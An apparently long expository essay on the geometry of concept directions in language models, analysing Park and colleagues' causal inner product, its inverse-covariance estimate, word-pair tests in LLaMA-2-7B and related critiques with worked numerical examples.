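*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) derives that, under an equal and vanishingly small penalty on the context and unembedding vectors, their directions converge to a particular factorisation of a table of logits. This factorisation depends only on which words follow which contexts in the data and is unique up to rotation, so it would fix all the angles. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, found that its main directions can correspond to concepts, such as animals versus plants in a small artificial dataset. But the derivation assumes that each context vector can vary freely during training and that there are at least as many dimensions as words. LLaMA-2-7B has about an eighth as many dimensions as words, and weight decay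 acts on its context vectors only indirectly, through the weights that produce them.

Normalisation could also limit the choice of A, but in LLaMA-2 it leaves every geometry possible. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that cosines are meaningful if training keeps the vectors on a sphere, since stretching the space would push them off it. The last step in computing LLaMA-2's context vector brings it to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. One can rotate the network's internal vectors, adjust the weights of each layer to match, and then choose new multipliers. A rotation followed by a stretch along the axes can produce any inner product M, so for every geometry there is a network with LLaMA-2's architecture and exactly its outputs.

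The Gemma models tie their embeddings, using one matrix for their tokens' input and unembedding vectors, so stretching the unembedding vectors would also change the first layer's input. Most choices of A would then alter the model's behaviour unless the other layers could compensate. This makes Gemma's angles less arbitrary, but doesn't show that they reflect meaning.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for why the ordinary dot product puts many unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 nearly at right angles. In its mathematical model, each token is a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a text settles some of these and leaves the others open. If a text settles that the next word is female, "king" should have probability zero. A softmax can't reach zero, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the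 vectors in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, keeps making them longer. If the context vectors are held fixed, the direction of the difference between "queen" and "king" converges to the one that separates texts whose next word is female from those whose next word is male by the widest margin. This direction is the same for every pair of words that differ only in sex, so the differences become parallel.

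If the context vectors are trained too, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, the difference between female and male contexts ends up pointing in the same direction as the difference between "queen" and "king". This alignment can make unrelated concepts orthogonal. A change of context that affects only sex doesn't change the log-odds of French over English, so its dot product with v is zero. If that change points along u, then u·v is also zero.

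The alignment proofs cover only a simplified part of the training problem, with two contexts and one concept. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more, within each space and between the two. Jiang and colleagues also compared LLaMA-2-7B's context vectors for sentences in two languages. The differences between these vectors aligned better with the matching word directions than with others, though less closely than in the simulations. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions for orthogonality may fail in real models, for example because a token doesn't reveal the value of every concept.

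Given enough dimensions, the simulated models represented concepts in nearly orthogonal directions even when the concepts depended on each other in the data. If large models do the same, a right angle under the dot product is poor evidence that two concepts are independent.

Different parts of training can also favour different geometries. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Almost all of the best solutions differ from one another by arbitrary invertible maps. But the random noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data, selects solutions that agree up to rotation and scale by balancing the sizes of the gradients in neighbouring layers. Weight decay balances the sizes of the weights instead, and the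 two often conflict. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that robustness to noise in the weights forces two-layer linear networks to adopt a task-specific representation, while low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model is a fact about that model, but only about one set of weights and the procedure that produced them. They argue that researchers must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general, and that researchers rarely do this. Small experiments in *Context Staircase* (2026) support this requirement, since ten runs that differed only in their random seed produced visibly different arrangements of token vectors. A more direct test would be to train several large language models from different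 seeds and compare the angles between the same concept directions, which none of these studies did.

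## How do pairs of words define a concept's direction?

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about a text that can change while everything else stays the same, such as its language or the sex of the person it describes. They model a concept as a latent (unobserved) variable W. The context influences W, and W influences the output word Y. For simplicity, W has only two values, 0 and 1, and their order matters. In male⇒female, male is 0 and female is 1, while female⇒male would point the opposite way.

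Each concept W has counterfactual pairs of output words, written (Y(0), Y(1)). Y(0) is the output word if W is 0, and Y(1) is what it would have been if W were 1 and nothing else had changed. The pairs for male⇒female include ("king", "queen"), ("man", "woman") and ("actor", "actress"). Park and colleagues also assume that the output word determines the value of W, so "king" always means W = 0. Under this assumption, a list of word pairs is enough to specify a concept.

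The definition of a concept comes from work on Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) assumed that each caption in the model's training data was written by someone who looked at a picture, summed it up in some high-level facts, and wrote the caption from those facts. A concept is anything these facts determine, such as whether the picture shows a mathematician. Whether pixel 14 is red is not a concept, because nobody would need to know it to write a caption. A prompt then represents a probability distribution over concept values. For example, "a person" leaves the person's sex open. Park and colleagues kept the concept as the link between text and output, but replaced the picture with the next word.

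A language model has no separate step in which it chooses a value for W. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), which also adds a latent concept to text generation, acknowledges this and calls the addition a minor departure from reality. The proof below does not depend on such a step, because it uses only the word pairs and the softmax.

### Causal separability

Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if a word exists for each of the four combinations of their values. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because one combination would require a word that is both French and Russian. The concepts that change "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted" are not separable either, because no English verb form has both endings.

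Separability depends on which words exist, so separable concepts may still be correlated in real text. Even if nearly all French texts were about men, "reine" would still be a word. There is no formula for deciding whether two concepts are separable, so researchers have to judge from their knowledge of the language.

In the original work on pictures, Wang and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring each concept to control its own part of the picture, whatever the value of the other. Species and sex don't meet this condition because a male deer has antlers and a man doesn't, so no part of a picture shows sex independently of species. As Wang and colleagues expected, their method failed when they tried to edit one of these two concepts without the other. The same concepts are separable in words, however, because "stag", "doe", "man" and "woman" cover all four combinations.

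### The unembedding direction

A vector γ̄ is the unembedding direction of a concept W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

$$\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0))=\alpha\,\bar\gamma,\qquad \alpha>0$$

The number α can differ from pair to pair. "Queen" minus "king" could be twice γ̄ and "actress" minus "actor" three times γ̄, so the four words need not form a parallelogram. The length of γ̄ is arbitrary, since doubling γ̄ and halving every α leaves the word differences unchanged.

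The requirement that α be positive gives the direction a sign, which rules out some relations. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) give the example of "opposite" in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. "Impossible" is the opposite of "possible" and vice versa, so the difference between them would have to equal its own negative, which is true only of the zero vector. A concept that always puts the word with "un-" second, as in ("able", "unable"), avoids this problem.

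Park and colleagues' first theorem connects the direction to the model's predictions. Suppose we know that the next word is one of the two in a pair. The log-odds that it is Y(1) are then

$$\log\frac{P(Y(1)\mid x)}{P(Y(0)\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0))\big)=\alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma$$

The first step uses the softmax identity for any two tokens, and the second substitutes the definition of γ̄. The log-odds for every pair are therefore a positive multiple of the same product, λ·γ̄.

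For example, suppose α is 2 for "king" and "queen" and 3 for "actor" and "actress". After a text with λ·γ̄ = 0.5, the log-odds of the female word are 1 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second. If the next word is "king" or "queen", it is "queen" with probability 73%, and if it is "actor" or "actress", it is "actress" with probability 82%. After a text with λ·γ̄ = −0.4, the log-odds are −0.8 and −1.2, and the probabilities fall to 31% and 23%.

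### All pairs must move together

In both texts, the second pair's log-odds are 1.5 times the first's. This ratio is the same for every text, because dividing one pair's log-odds by the other's cancels λ·γ̄ and leaves the ratio of the two α's. The log-odds of any two of a concept's pairs are therefore proportional across all texts.

Requiring the differences to be exactly parallel is demanding. In a later experiment, Park and colleagues give LLaMA-2-7B the prompt "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", and its top prediction is "king". If the differences were exactly parallel, the model would also have to give "man" a higher probability than "woman" and "actor" a higher probability than "actress", with the log-odds of these pairs in the same ratio as in any other context, although the text is about playing cards.

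Marconato and colleagues also prove the converse. If one pair's log-odds are always β times another's, then λ·(a − βb) = 0 for every context vector λ, where a and b are the two pairs' difference vectors. If the context vectors span the whole space, a must equal βb. One could therefore check for parallel differences from a model's output probabilities alone.

This argument doesn't require the words to have meanings. Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between random strings such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could also be parallel. They suggest that parallel differences between meaningful words probably reflect regularities in how people write. Jiang and colleagues show that matching log-odds lead to parallel differences in their own model of text, under assumptions about the training data.

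In a real model, each difference is αγ̄ plus some remainder r, and the log-odds are αλ·γ̄ + λ·r. The remainder lets the model represent "queen" as a playing card or a chess piece. Even if r is short, λ·r can be large in a particular context, so good alignment does not guarantee nearly proportional log-odds.

### The test in LLaMA-2-7B

Park and colleagues tested whether 27 concepts have such directions in LLaMA-2-7B, using 641 pairs of single-token words.

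| Kind of concept | Concepts | Example pair | Pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb forms | 6 | accept, accepted | 27–47 |
| Words formed from verbs | 4 | begin, beginner | 6–14 |
| Adjective forms | 4 | bad, worse | 5–19 |
| Noun plurals | 1 | album, albums | 63 |
| Relations of meaning | 5 | Austria, Vienna | 11–21 |
| Possessive pronouns | 1 | he, his | 4 |
| Capitalisation | 1 | always, Always | 34 |
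| Word frequency | 1 | bad, terrible | 32 |
| Translation | 4 | April, avril | 22–46 |

Twenty-two of the concepts come from the BATS analogy set. The other five are the four translation concepts and the one for word frequency. BATS also supplied the word pairs for 18 of its 22 concepts. ChatGPT-4 supplied the pairs for three of the remaining four and for the five added concepts, and the capital-city pairs came from an existing file.

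Park and colleagues estimated a concept's direction, γ̄, by averaging the differences between the unembedding vectors of the words in each pair. A pair included in this average will tend to align with it, especially in a list of only four pairs. They therefore left out each pair in turn, computed the direction from the remaining pairs, and projected the omitted pair's difference onto it using the inverse-covariance inner product. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words.

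The omitted pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except thing⇒part, which has pairs such as ("bus", "seats"). The paper's appendix mentions thing⇒part only as an example of the concepts that failed, which leaves open whether there were others. The failure of thing⇒part is not surprising, because a bus also has wheels and doors, and "seats" differs from "bus" in many respects.

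It is more surprising that thing⇒color passed, since "ant" and "black" are hardly the same word with one concept changed. The way the direction is estimated suggests an explanation:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\gamma(y_i(1))-\gamma(y_i(0))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma(y_i(1))-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma(y_i(0))$$

The right-hand side is the average of all the second words minus the average of all the first words, so it doesn't depend on how the words are paired. Pairing "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen" would give the same direction as pairing "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress". If the words for colours lie close together and away from the words for things, most differences between a colour and a thing will align with this direction, however they are paired.

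The test is therefore good evidence that the two groups of words are separated along a common direction. That separation is a weaker property than the theorem's condition, which applies to each pair separately. A stricter test would compare the real pairs with shuffled pairs from the same list instead of random words from the whole vocabulary.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) later reused the 27 lists in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, running them through models from the LLaMA, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the vectors that the models computed for the words. Each classifier's weights lined up with the average difference for its own concept and much less with those for other concepts. The match within each concept is weak evidence, because the classifier and the average came from the same pairs.

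The lists have also grown. For *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues collected the tokens a model generates after openings such as "I don't want to". They then had Claude sort the verbs into more than 300 pairs, still of single tokens, covering three changes of verb form and English⇒French.

### Objections to word pairs

The same pair of words can illustrate several concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter as well as in gender, and are neighbouring ranks in a deck of cards. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, calls it a hidden assumption that each pair corresponds to only one concept.

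Averaging over many pairs mostly cancels whatever is peculiar to one pair, such as the change from k to q in "king" and "queen". If these peculiarities are independent and similar in size, averaging n pairs shrinks the error by a factor of √n, which is about 3.3 for the 11 pairs of male⇒female but only 2 for the four pairs of pronouns. Averaging can't remove anything else that the pairs have in common. If the female word is usually the rarer one, the direction for male⇒female will also contain some of the direction for frequent⇒infrequent.

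Another approach is to filter the vectors. Feucht and colleagues filtered LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally as it processes a word. They built the filter from the weights of attention heads that copy the meanings of words. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, the filter raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. A filter made from heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". So the difference between two words' vectors mixes meaning with spelling, but filters can partly separate them.

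Tokenisation causes two further problems. Park and colleagues had to leave out words that split into several tokens, such as "princess", which is why some of the lists are so short. Also, the token "bas", French for "low", begins the word "basalt", so a text about volcanic rock may raise the token's probability without being French. Park and colleagues say they can't fix this second problem and it adds a lot of noise to their results.

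The most serious limitation is that many concepts have no word pairs. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single word in it makes it untrue, and swapping one word for another won't turn untruthfulness in general into truthfulness. The same goes for sycophancy, another example in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry*. (Concepts without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, require a different definition.)

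Even where pairs exist, the direction depends on which ones a researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues note that Park and colleagues studied gender through pairs like "king" and "queen", while the researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge feature studied gender bias through sentences that begin "I asked the nurse a question, and". These are different concepts under the same name, so evidence for one direction isn't evidence for the other.

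### Pairs of prompts instead of words

Nguyen and Leng replace the words with pairs of prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. For each pair, they subtract one internal vector of the model from the other and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a unit vector l. They assume that these unit vectors scatter around the concept's true direction μ according to the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. Its density is proportional to exp(κμ·l), where a larger κ means less scatter. For k pairs, the log-likelihood is

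$$\text{constant}+\kappa\,\mu\cdot(l_1+l_2+\dots+l_k)$$

The likelihood is largest when μ, the concept's direction, points the same way as the sum of the unit vectors. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore almost the average of the differences between paired words' vectors, except that every pair has the same weight regardless of the length of its difference.

They used only six question-and-answer examples to find a direction for truthfulness in three sizes of LLaMA-2, then used it to choose answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. Average accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 60.7% for a direction found by principal component analysis and 47.2% for the better of two ways of asking the model directly. Their method also beat principal component analysis on five other sets of questions, by 0.1 to 9 percentage points.

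They also fed Park and colleagues' word lists to LLaMA-2-7B as prompts. Adding the resulting male⇒female direction to the model's last layer made "queen" more likely relative to "king", as it should. Adding the direction from principal components made "queen" less likely relative to "king", but this is weak evidence against that direction because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

These results show that a concept can have a useful direction without any word pairs. They are weak evidence on whether the statistical model was necessary, because plain averaging gave very similar directions. Scaling the differences with the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors also had little effect.

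This flexibility comes with a weaker definition of a concept. Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a unit vector in an assumed space, so they have no counterpart to the theorem about log-odds. Their vectors are also in the same space as the context vectors, where Park and colleagues define a separate embedding direction, so truthfulness still has no unembedding direction. A pair of prompts can also differ in several respects, just as a pair of words can.

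### Words of several tokens

In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) keep the unembedding vectors but extend the method to words made up of any number of tokens. They take their words from a multilingual version of WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. For most models, fewer than 1% of its entries are single tokens.

Valois and colleagues represent a word as a frame, an ordered list of its tokens' unembedding vectors, which are linearly independent. Order matters because Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad", so averaging the tokens' vectors would give both words the same vector. To compare two frames, they take the inverse-covariance inner product of the two first tokens' vectors, then of the two second tokens' vectors, and so on. They add the results and divide by the square root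 of the product of the two frames' lengths. A concept is the average frame of a group of words with a shared meaning, and male⇒female is the difference between two such averages.

In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3, over 99% of the words met the condition for being a frame. But this condition is hard to fail, as Valois and colleagues partly acknowledge, because a few vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent. They also found that words project positively onto the frame of their own concept, while random frames project close to zero. This result is more informative, but each word contributed to the average it was compared with, so some of the positive projection comes from comparing the word partly with itself.

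They then used concepts to guide text generation. At each step, they took the model's k most likely tokens and picked the one that best matched a chosen concept. Using the difference between the frames for "woman" and "man", they shifted the output of Llama 3.1 70B towards "woman", and the shift was stronger with larger k. They measured this for only one concept.

Comparing tokens by position can produce odd results. If "meatless" and "meatball" share their first token and their second tokens are unrelated, their similarity is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, even though "meatless" means without meat and a meatball is usually made of it.

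The log-odds theorem doesn't extend to frames either. The log-odds of "princess" over a single-token word w are

$$\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{prin})-\gamma(w)\big)+\log P(\text{cess}\mid x,\text{prin})$$

The first term is linear in the context vector. The second depends on a new context vector, which the model computes after producing "prin", and on a softmax denominator that no longer cancels.

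## Which inner product makes independent concepts orthogonal?

Training leaves the inner product open, so Park and colleagues chose one by deciding what a right angle should mean. They define a causal inner product as any inner product under which the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. If M is its matrix, then

$$\langle\bar\gamma_W,\bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C=\bar\gamma_W^\top M\,\bar\gamma_Z=0$$

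for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. Male⇒female and English⇒French must therefore be at right angles.

Park and colleagues chose an inner product that makes the two directions orthogonal, so the orthogonality is stipulated rather than discovered. Veitch presented it as a requirement that the researchers imposed, and added that the dot product generally doesn't meet it.

The stipulation serves to connect word directions to steering. To change a text's sex and leave its language alone, we need a displacement of the context vector that has a positive dot product with γ̄_W, the unembedding direction for male⇒female, and a zero dot product with γ̄_Z, the one for English⇒French. Park and colleagues call the direction of this displacement the concept's embedding direction, λ̄_W. If M is a causal inner product, the vector Mγ̄_W has both properties. Its dot product with γ̄_Z is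 γ̄_ZᵀMγ̄_W, which is zero by definition, and its dot product with γ̄_W is the squared length of γ̄_W under this inner product, which is positive. So a single matrix M turns every concept's unembedding direction into its embedding direction, as long as each concept has enough separable partners to determine that direction uniquely.

The definition is easy to satisfy for a small number of concepts. Given any 27 linearly independent directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some M makes them all exactly orthogonal, whether or not the concepts are separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the definition would even admit an inner product that is zero for any two different vectors. The objection is fair in substance, since the definition doesn't limit how many other directions are orthogonal too, but no such inner product exists, because the inner product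 of a with 2a is twice the squared length of a. Finding an M that fits a list of concepts would therefore be poor evidence about the model. A formula that produced the right angles without using the list would be more informative.

### Deriving the formula

In principle, one could solve for M by estimating the directions of many concepts. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because it takes too many concepts and each estimate is noisy, so they use the statistics of the vocabulary instead.

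Park and colleagues start from the idea that knowing a random word's value for one concept doesn't help much in predicting its value for a separable concept. If we learn that a word is French, for example, we still don't know much about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The product λ̄_W·γ acts as a word's coordinate for concept W because it doesn't change when γ moves along the direction of a separable concept. Park and colleagues assume that the coordinates λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ of two separable concepts are independent when every token is equally likely to be drawn. The proof needs only the weaker condition that the coordinates are uncorrelated.

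They also assume that a causal inner product exists, and that there are d concepts, all separable from one another, whose directions are linearly independent. Scale each direction to length 1 under M, and let G be the matrix with these directions as its columns. Orthogonality and unit length together mean that

$$G^\top MG=I\quad\Rightarrow\quad M^{-1}=GG^\top$$

The embedding directions are the columns of MG. The covariance between the coordinates of concepts i and j is therefore γ̄_iᵀM Cov(γ) Mγ̄_j, which is zero by assumption unless i = j. The matrix of all these covariances is diagonal, and Park and colleagues call it D⁻¹:

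$$G^\top M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,MG=D^{-1}$$

Since GᵀM = G⁻¹, the left-hand side equals G⁻¹Cov(γ)G⁻ᵀ. Inverting both sides gives

$$G^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}G=D$$

If D is the identity matrix, then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. This is the inverse-covariance inner product, which we can compute from the unembedding vectors without knowing any concepts.

The formula also deals with the arbitrary coordinates that training leaves behind. Replacing every γ by Aγ + β changes the covariance matrix to A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the inner product of the moved directions is

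$$(A\bar\gamma_W)^\top\big(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\big)^{-1}(A\bar\gamma_Z)=\bar\gamma_W^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z$$

The angles stay the same for every A, even if all of the premises above are false. They would also stay the same if the covariance were computed with any other fixed weights on the tokens, so this doesn't show that equal weights are right.

### The four words again

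In the four-word model, u = (1, 0) represents male⇒female and v = (1, 1) represents English⇒French. Under the dot product, the angle between these two directions is 45 degrees. The mean of the four unembedding vectors is (1, 0.5).

| Word | γ | γ minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) |

Averaging the squares and products of the deviations gives

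$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}=4\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then Mv = (0, 4), so uᵀMv = 0 and vᵀMv = 4. Also, Mu = (4, −4), so uᵀMu = 4. Under the inner product defined by M, u and v are therefore orthogonal, and both have squared length 4.

The vector Mu points along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the earlier context vector (−1, −2) gives (0, −3), which makes "queen" as likely as "king" and leaves the combined probability of the two French words at 5%. Adding u itself had raised it to 12%.

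### The free parameters in D

The inverse covariance is only one of many causal inner products for these four words. The others all have the form

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}a&-a\\-a&a+b\end{pmatrix},\qquad a,b>0$$

where a is the squared length of u and b is the squared length of v. The estimate has a = b = 4, but u and v are orthogonal for any positive a and b.

A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 degrees of freedom, and requiring d directions to be orthogonal removes d(d−1)/2 of them. In LLaMA-2-7B this leaves 4,096 of about 8.4 million, one for the length of each concept direction. The matrix D represents these lengths. Each diagonal entry of D⁻¹ is the variance of one concept's coordinate over the vocabulary when its direction has length 1. Setting D = I sets the unit of length for each concept so that this variance is 1.

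Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing D, and that they take D = I because it gives a simple formula. It is also the only choice, up to an overall scale, for which the covariance alone determines M. Any other D would also require G, which consists of the 4,096 concept directions that the formula was meant to do without. These conveniences are not evidence that concepts have equal variance in any meaningful sense.

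*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) similarly proposes whitening as a canonical choice of coordinates for a network's internal vectors. In its experiment on images of digits, the variances along the principal components ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, and whitening set them all to 1. But whitened vectors stay whitened when rotated, so whitening alone doesn't single out any directions as concepts.

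The right angles between the d separable concepts don't depend on D, but other angles generally do. For example, the direction from "king" to "reine" is u + v. Its cosine with u is √(a/(a+b)), which is 0.71 if u and v are equally long and 0.32 if v is three times as long as u. The cosine between two concepts that aren't separable, such as English⇒French and French⇒Spanish, therefore depends partly on the arbitrary choice of D, as do comparisons of length between concepts.

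### A gap in the vocabulary

Now remove "reine" from the vocabulary. The covariance over the remaining three words gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=3\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The inner product of u and v is now 3, and both have squared length 6, so their cosine is 0.5. The vectors for "king", "queen" and "roi" haven't changed, but the only French word left is male, so sex and language are now correlated over the vocabulary, which violates the formula's assumption.

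Orthogonality can fail even when two concepts are causally separable. In the four-word vocabulary, removing "reine" leaves one of the four combinations without a word, so one could argue that the two concepts are no longer causally separable. Suppose we add "man", "woman", "homme" and "femme", shifted from the royal words by a third independent direction for royal⇒common. With all eight words, the three directions are orthogonal under the inverse covariance. If we then remove "reine", every pair of concepts still has a word for each of its four combinations, but the cosine between sex and language is 0.2.

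Causally separable concepts can have correlated coordinates, because causal separability only requires that the four combinations exist, not that they occur in the proportions that would make the coordinates uncorrelated. In this example, a causal inner product still exists because the three directions are linearly independent, but the inverse covariance isn't one.

One missing word barely affects a covariance over 32,000 tokens, but systematic gaps could matter more. If a tokenizer split female words into several tokens more often in French than in English, it would introduce a correlation between sex and language unrelated to what the words mean.

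### Are equal weights right?

Park and colleagues draw words from the vocabulary rather than from ordinary text because separable concepts may well be correlated in text. Suppose that "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" make up 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% of the royal words in a collection of texts. The French words are mostly male, so a covariance weighted by these frequencies gives u and v a cosine of 0.2, even though all four words are present.

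Equal weights avoid this problem but make the result depend on the tokenizer. A rare symbol or a fragment such as "cess" counts as much as "the". Designers choose a vocabulary to encode text efficiently, and there is no obvious reason this should make unrelated concepts uncorrelated. Weighting tokens by their frequency would give another estimate, and in later work Park and colleagues use weights that depend on the context.

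Whether to centre the vectors is a similar but smaller choice. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) uses the average of γγᵀ without subtracting the mean vector. Adding the same vector to every γ changes this average but leaves the covariance and the model's probabilities unchanged. In the four-word model with "king" at the origin, the uncentred version gives u and v a cosine of −0.5. But for the real models in *Concepts Whisper*, centring left the main effect unchanged or made it slightly stronger.

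### Are there enough separable concepts?

For LLaMA-2-7B, the derivation needs 4,096 mutually separable concepts. Park and colleagues tested only 27, and many of those, including the changes of verb form, aren't separable from one another.

The first version of Park and colleagues' paper, from November 2023, makes the requirement look even harder to meet. It gives verb tense and noun plurality as an example of concepts that are not separable, because they apply to different kinds of word. The published version omits this example. By the same reasoning, male⇒female isn't separable from most changes to verbs or adjectives, since "actress" has no past tense or comparative. The concepts in a separable set would then all have to apply to some of the same words, and it's hard to imagine thousands of such concepts.

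Orthogonality also follows from a weaker premise. Suppose that k concepts have uncorrelated coordinates, and that the rest of each unembedding vector lies in a complementary subspace and is uncorrelated with these coordinates. In a basis made up of the k directions and a basis of that subspace, the covariance matrix is block diagonal, and so is its inverse. The k directions are then orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹, even if k is only 27. This premise doesn't require an implausible number of concepts, but its assumption about the rest of the vector is also hard to verify.

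### Does a causal inner product exist?

Park and colleagues' theorem gives the form of a causal inner product if one exists, but doesn't prove that one exists. A model with more than d mutually separable concepts, each with its own direction, can't have one, and a model with far fewer may not have one either.

If we add Russian words to the two-dimensional four-word model, English⇒Russian also has a direction, w. French and Russian aren't separable from each other, so v and w can be at any angle. But both are separable from sex, so u must be orthogonal to both v and w. If v and w aren't parallel, they span the plane, so u is a combination of them and would have to be orthogonal to itself, which no inner product allows for a nonzero vector.

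A causal inner product can exist only if no concept's direction is a linear combination of the directions of concepts separable from it. In LLaMA-2-7B, the directions of all concepts separable from male⇒female, including every language pair, would have to lie in a subspace of at most 4,095 dimensions that doesn't contain the male⇒female direction. The directions are also estimated from short word lists, so a realistic aim is an inner product that makes separable concepts nearly orthogonal.

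### The definition and the estimate

Later authors often use the name "causal inner product" for the inverse-covariance formula. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, define it as γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, and *Concepts Whisper* does much the same with its uncentred matrix. Even Park and colleagues' slides for a 2023 workshop use one symbol for both the original definition and the formula. The statement "separable concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product" is true by definition in the original sense, but if the name refers to the inverse-covariance estimate, the statement is an empirical claim and could be false.

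The estimate can also make concept directions orthogonal when the definition doesn't require it. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish aren't separable, because no word is both French and Spanish. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of a language vector and a meaning vector, the language vectors are linearly independent of each other and of the meaning vectors, and language and meaning are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. Then the inverse-covariance inner product of these two language directions is exactly zero, however many tokens each language has. Marinov and colleagues found that most pairs of language directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. In such cases, the orthogonality follows from how the tokens are distributed and doesn't show that the concepts can vary independently.

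Park and colleagues checked the assumption of uncorrelated coordinates in LLaMA-2-7B. They computed λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ for all 32,000 tokens and plotted one against the other. The coordinates for male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated. Those for two changes of verb form, "accept" to "accepts" and "add" to "adding", were correlated, as expected for concepts that aren't separable.

This is weaker support than it seems, because they computed the embedding directions from the formula, as λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. The covariance of the two coordinates is then

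$$\bar\gamma_W^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z=\bar\gamma_W^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z$$

which is the inner product of the two unembedding directions. The plots therefore repeat, for two pairs of concepts, the test of whether their directions are orthogonal under the estimate. They can't test D = I either, since each coordinate automatically has variance 1 once its direction has length 1.

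An independent check would estimate the embedding directions from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the" and "She is the", and then measure the correlation of the resulting coordinates over the vocabulary. Park and colleagues avoided this method because it is hard to find prompts that change one concept without changing any of the concepts separable from it.

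## What does whitening change in an unevenly spread vocabulary?

The inverse-covariance inner product is the ordinary dot product taken after whitening. If W = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is the inverse covariance, then

$$a^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}b=(Wa)\cdot(Wb)$$

A cosine under this inner product is therefore the usual cosine between two whitened vectors. If the vocabulary had the same variance in every direction, Cov(γ) would be a multiple of the identity matrix and whitening would not change the angle between any two concept directions. The more uneven the variances, the more the angles can change.

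### The procedure

To whiten a vocabulary, we subtract the mean vector from every unembedding vector and find the principal axes, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. We then divide each vector's coordinate along each axis by the standard deviation along that axis.

Four words at (40, 1), (40, −1), (20, 1) and (20, −1) have mean (30, 0), so the centred vectors are (±10, ±1). The variances are 100 and 1, and the coordinate axes are the principal axes. Dividing by the standard deviations, 10 and 1, gives (±1, ±1).

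| Cosine of (40, 1) with | Raw | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, −1) | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0 |
| (20, 1) | 1.000 | −0.98 | 0 |
| (20, −1) | 0.997 | −1 | −1 |

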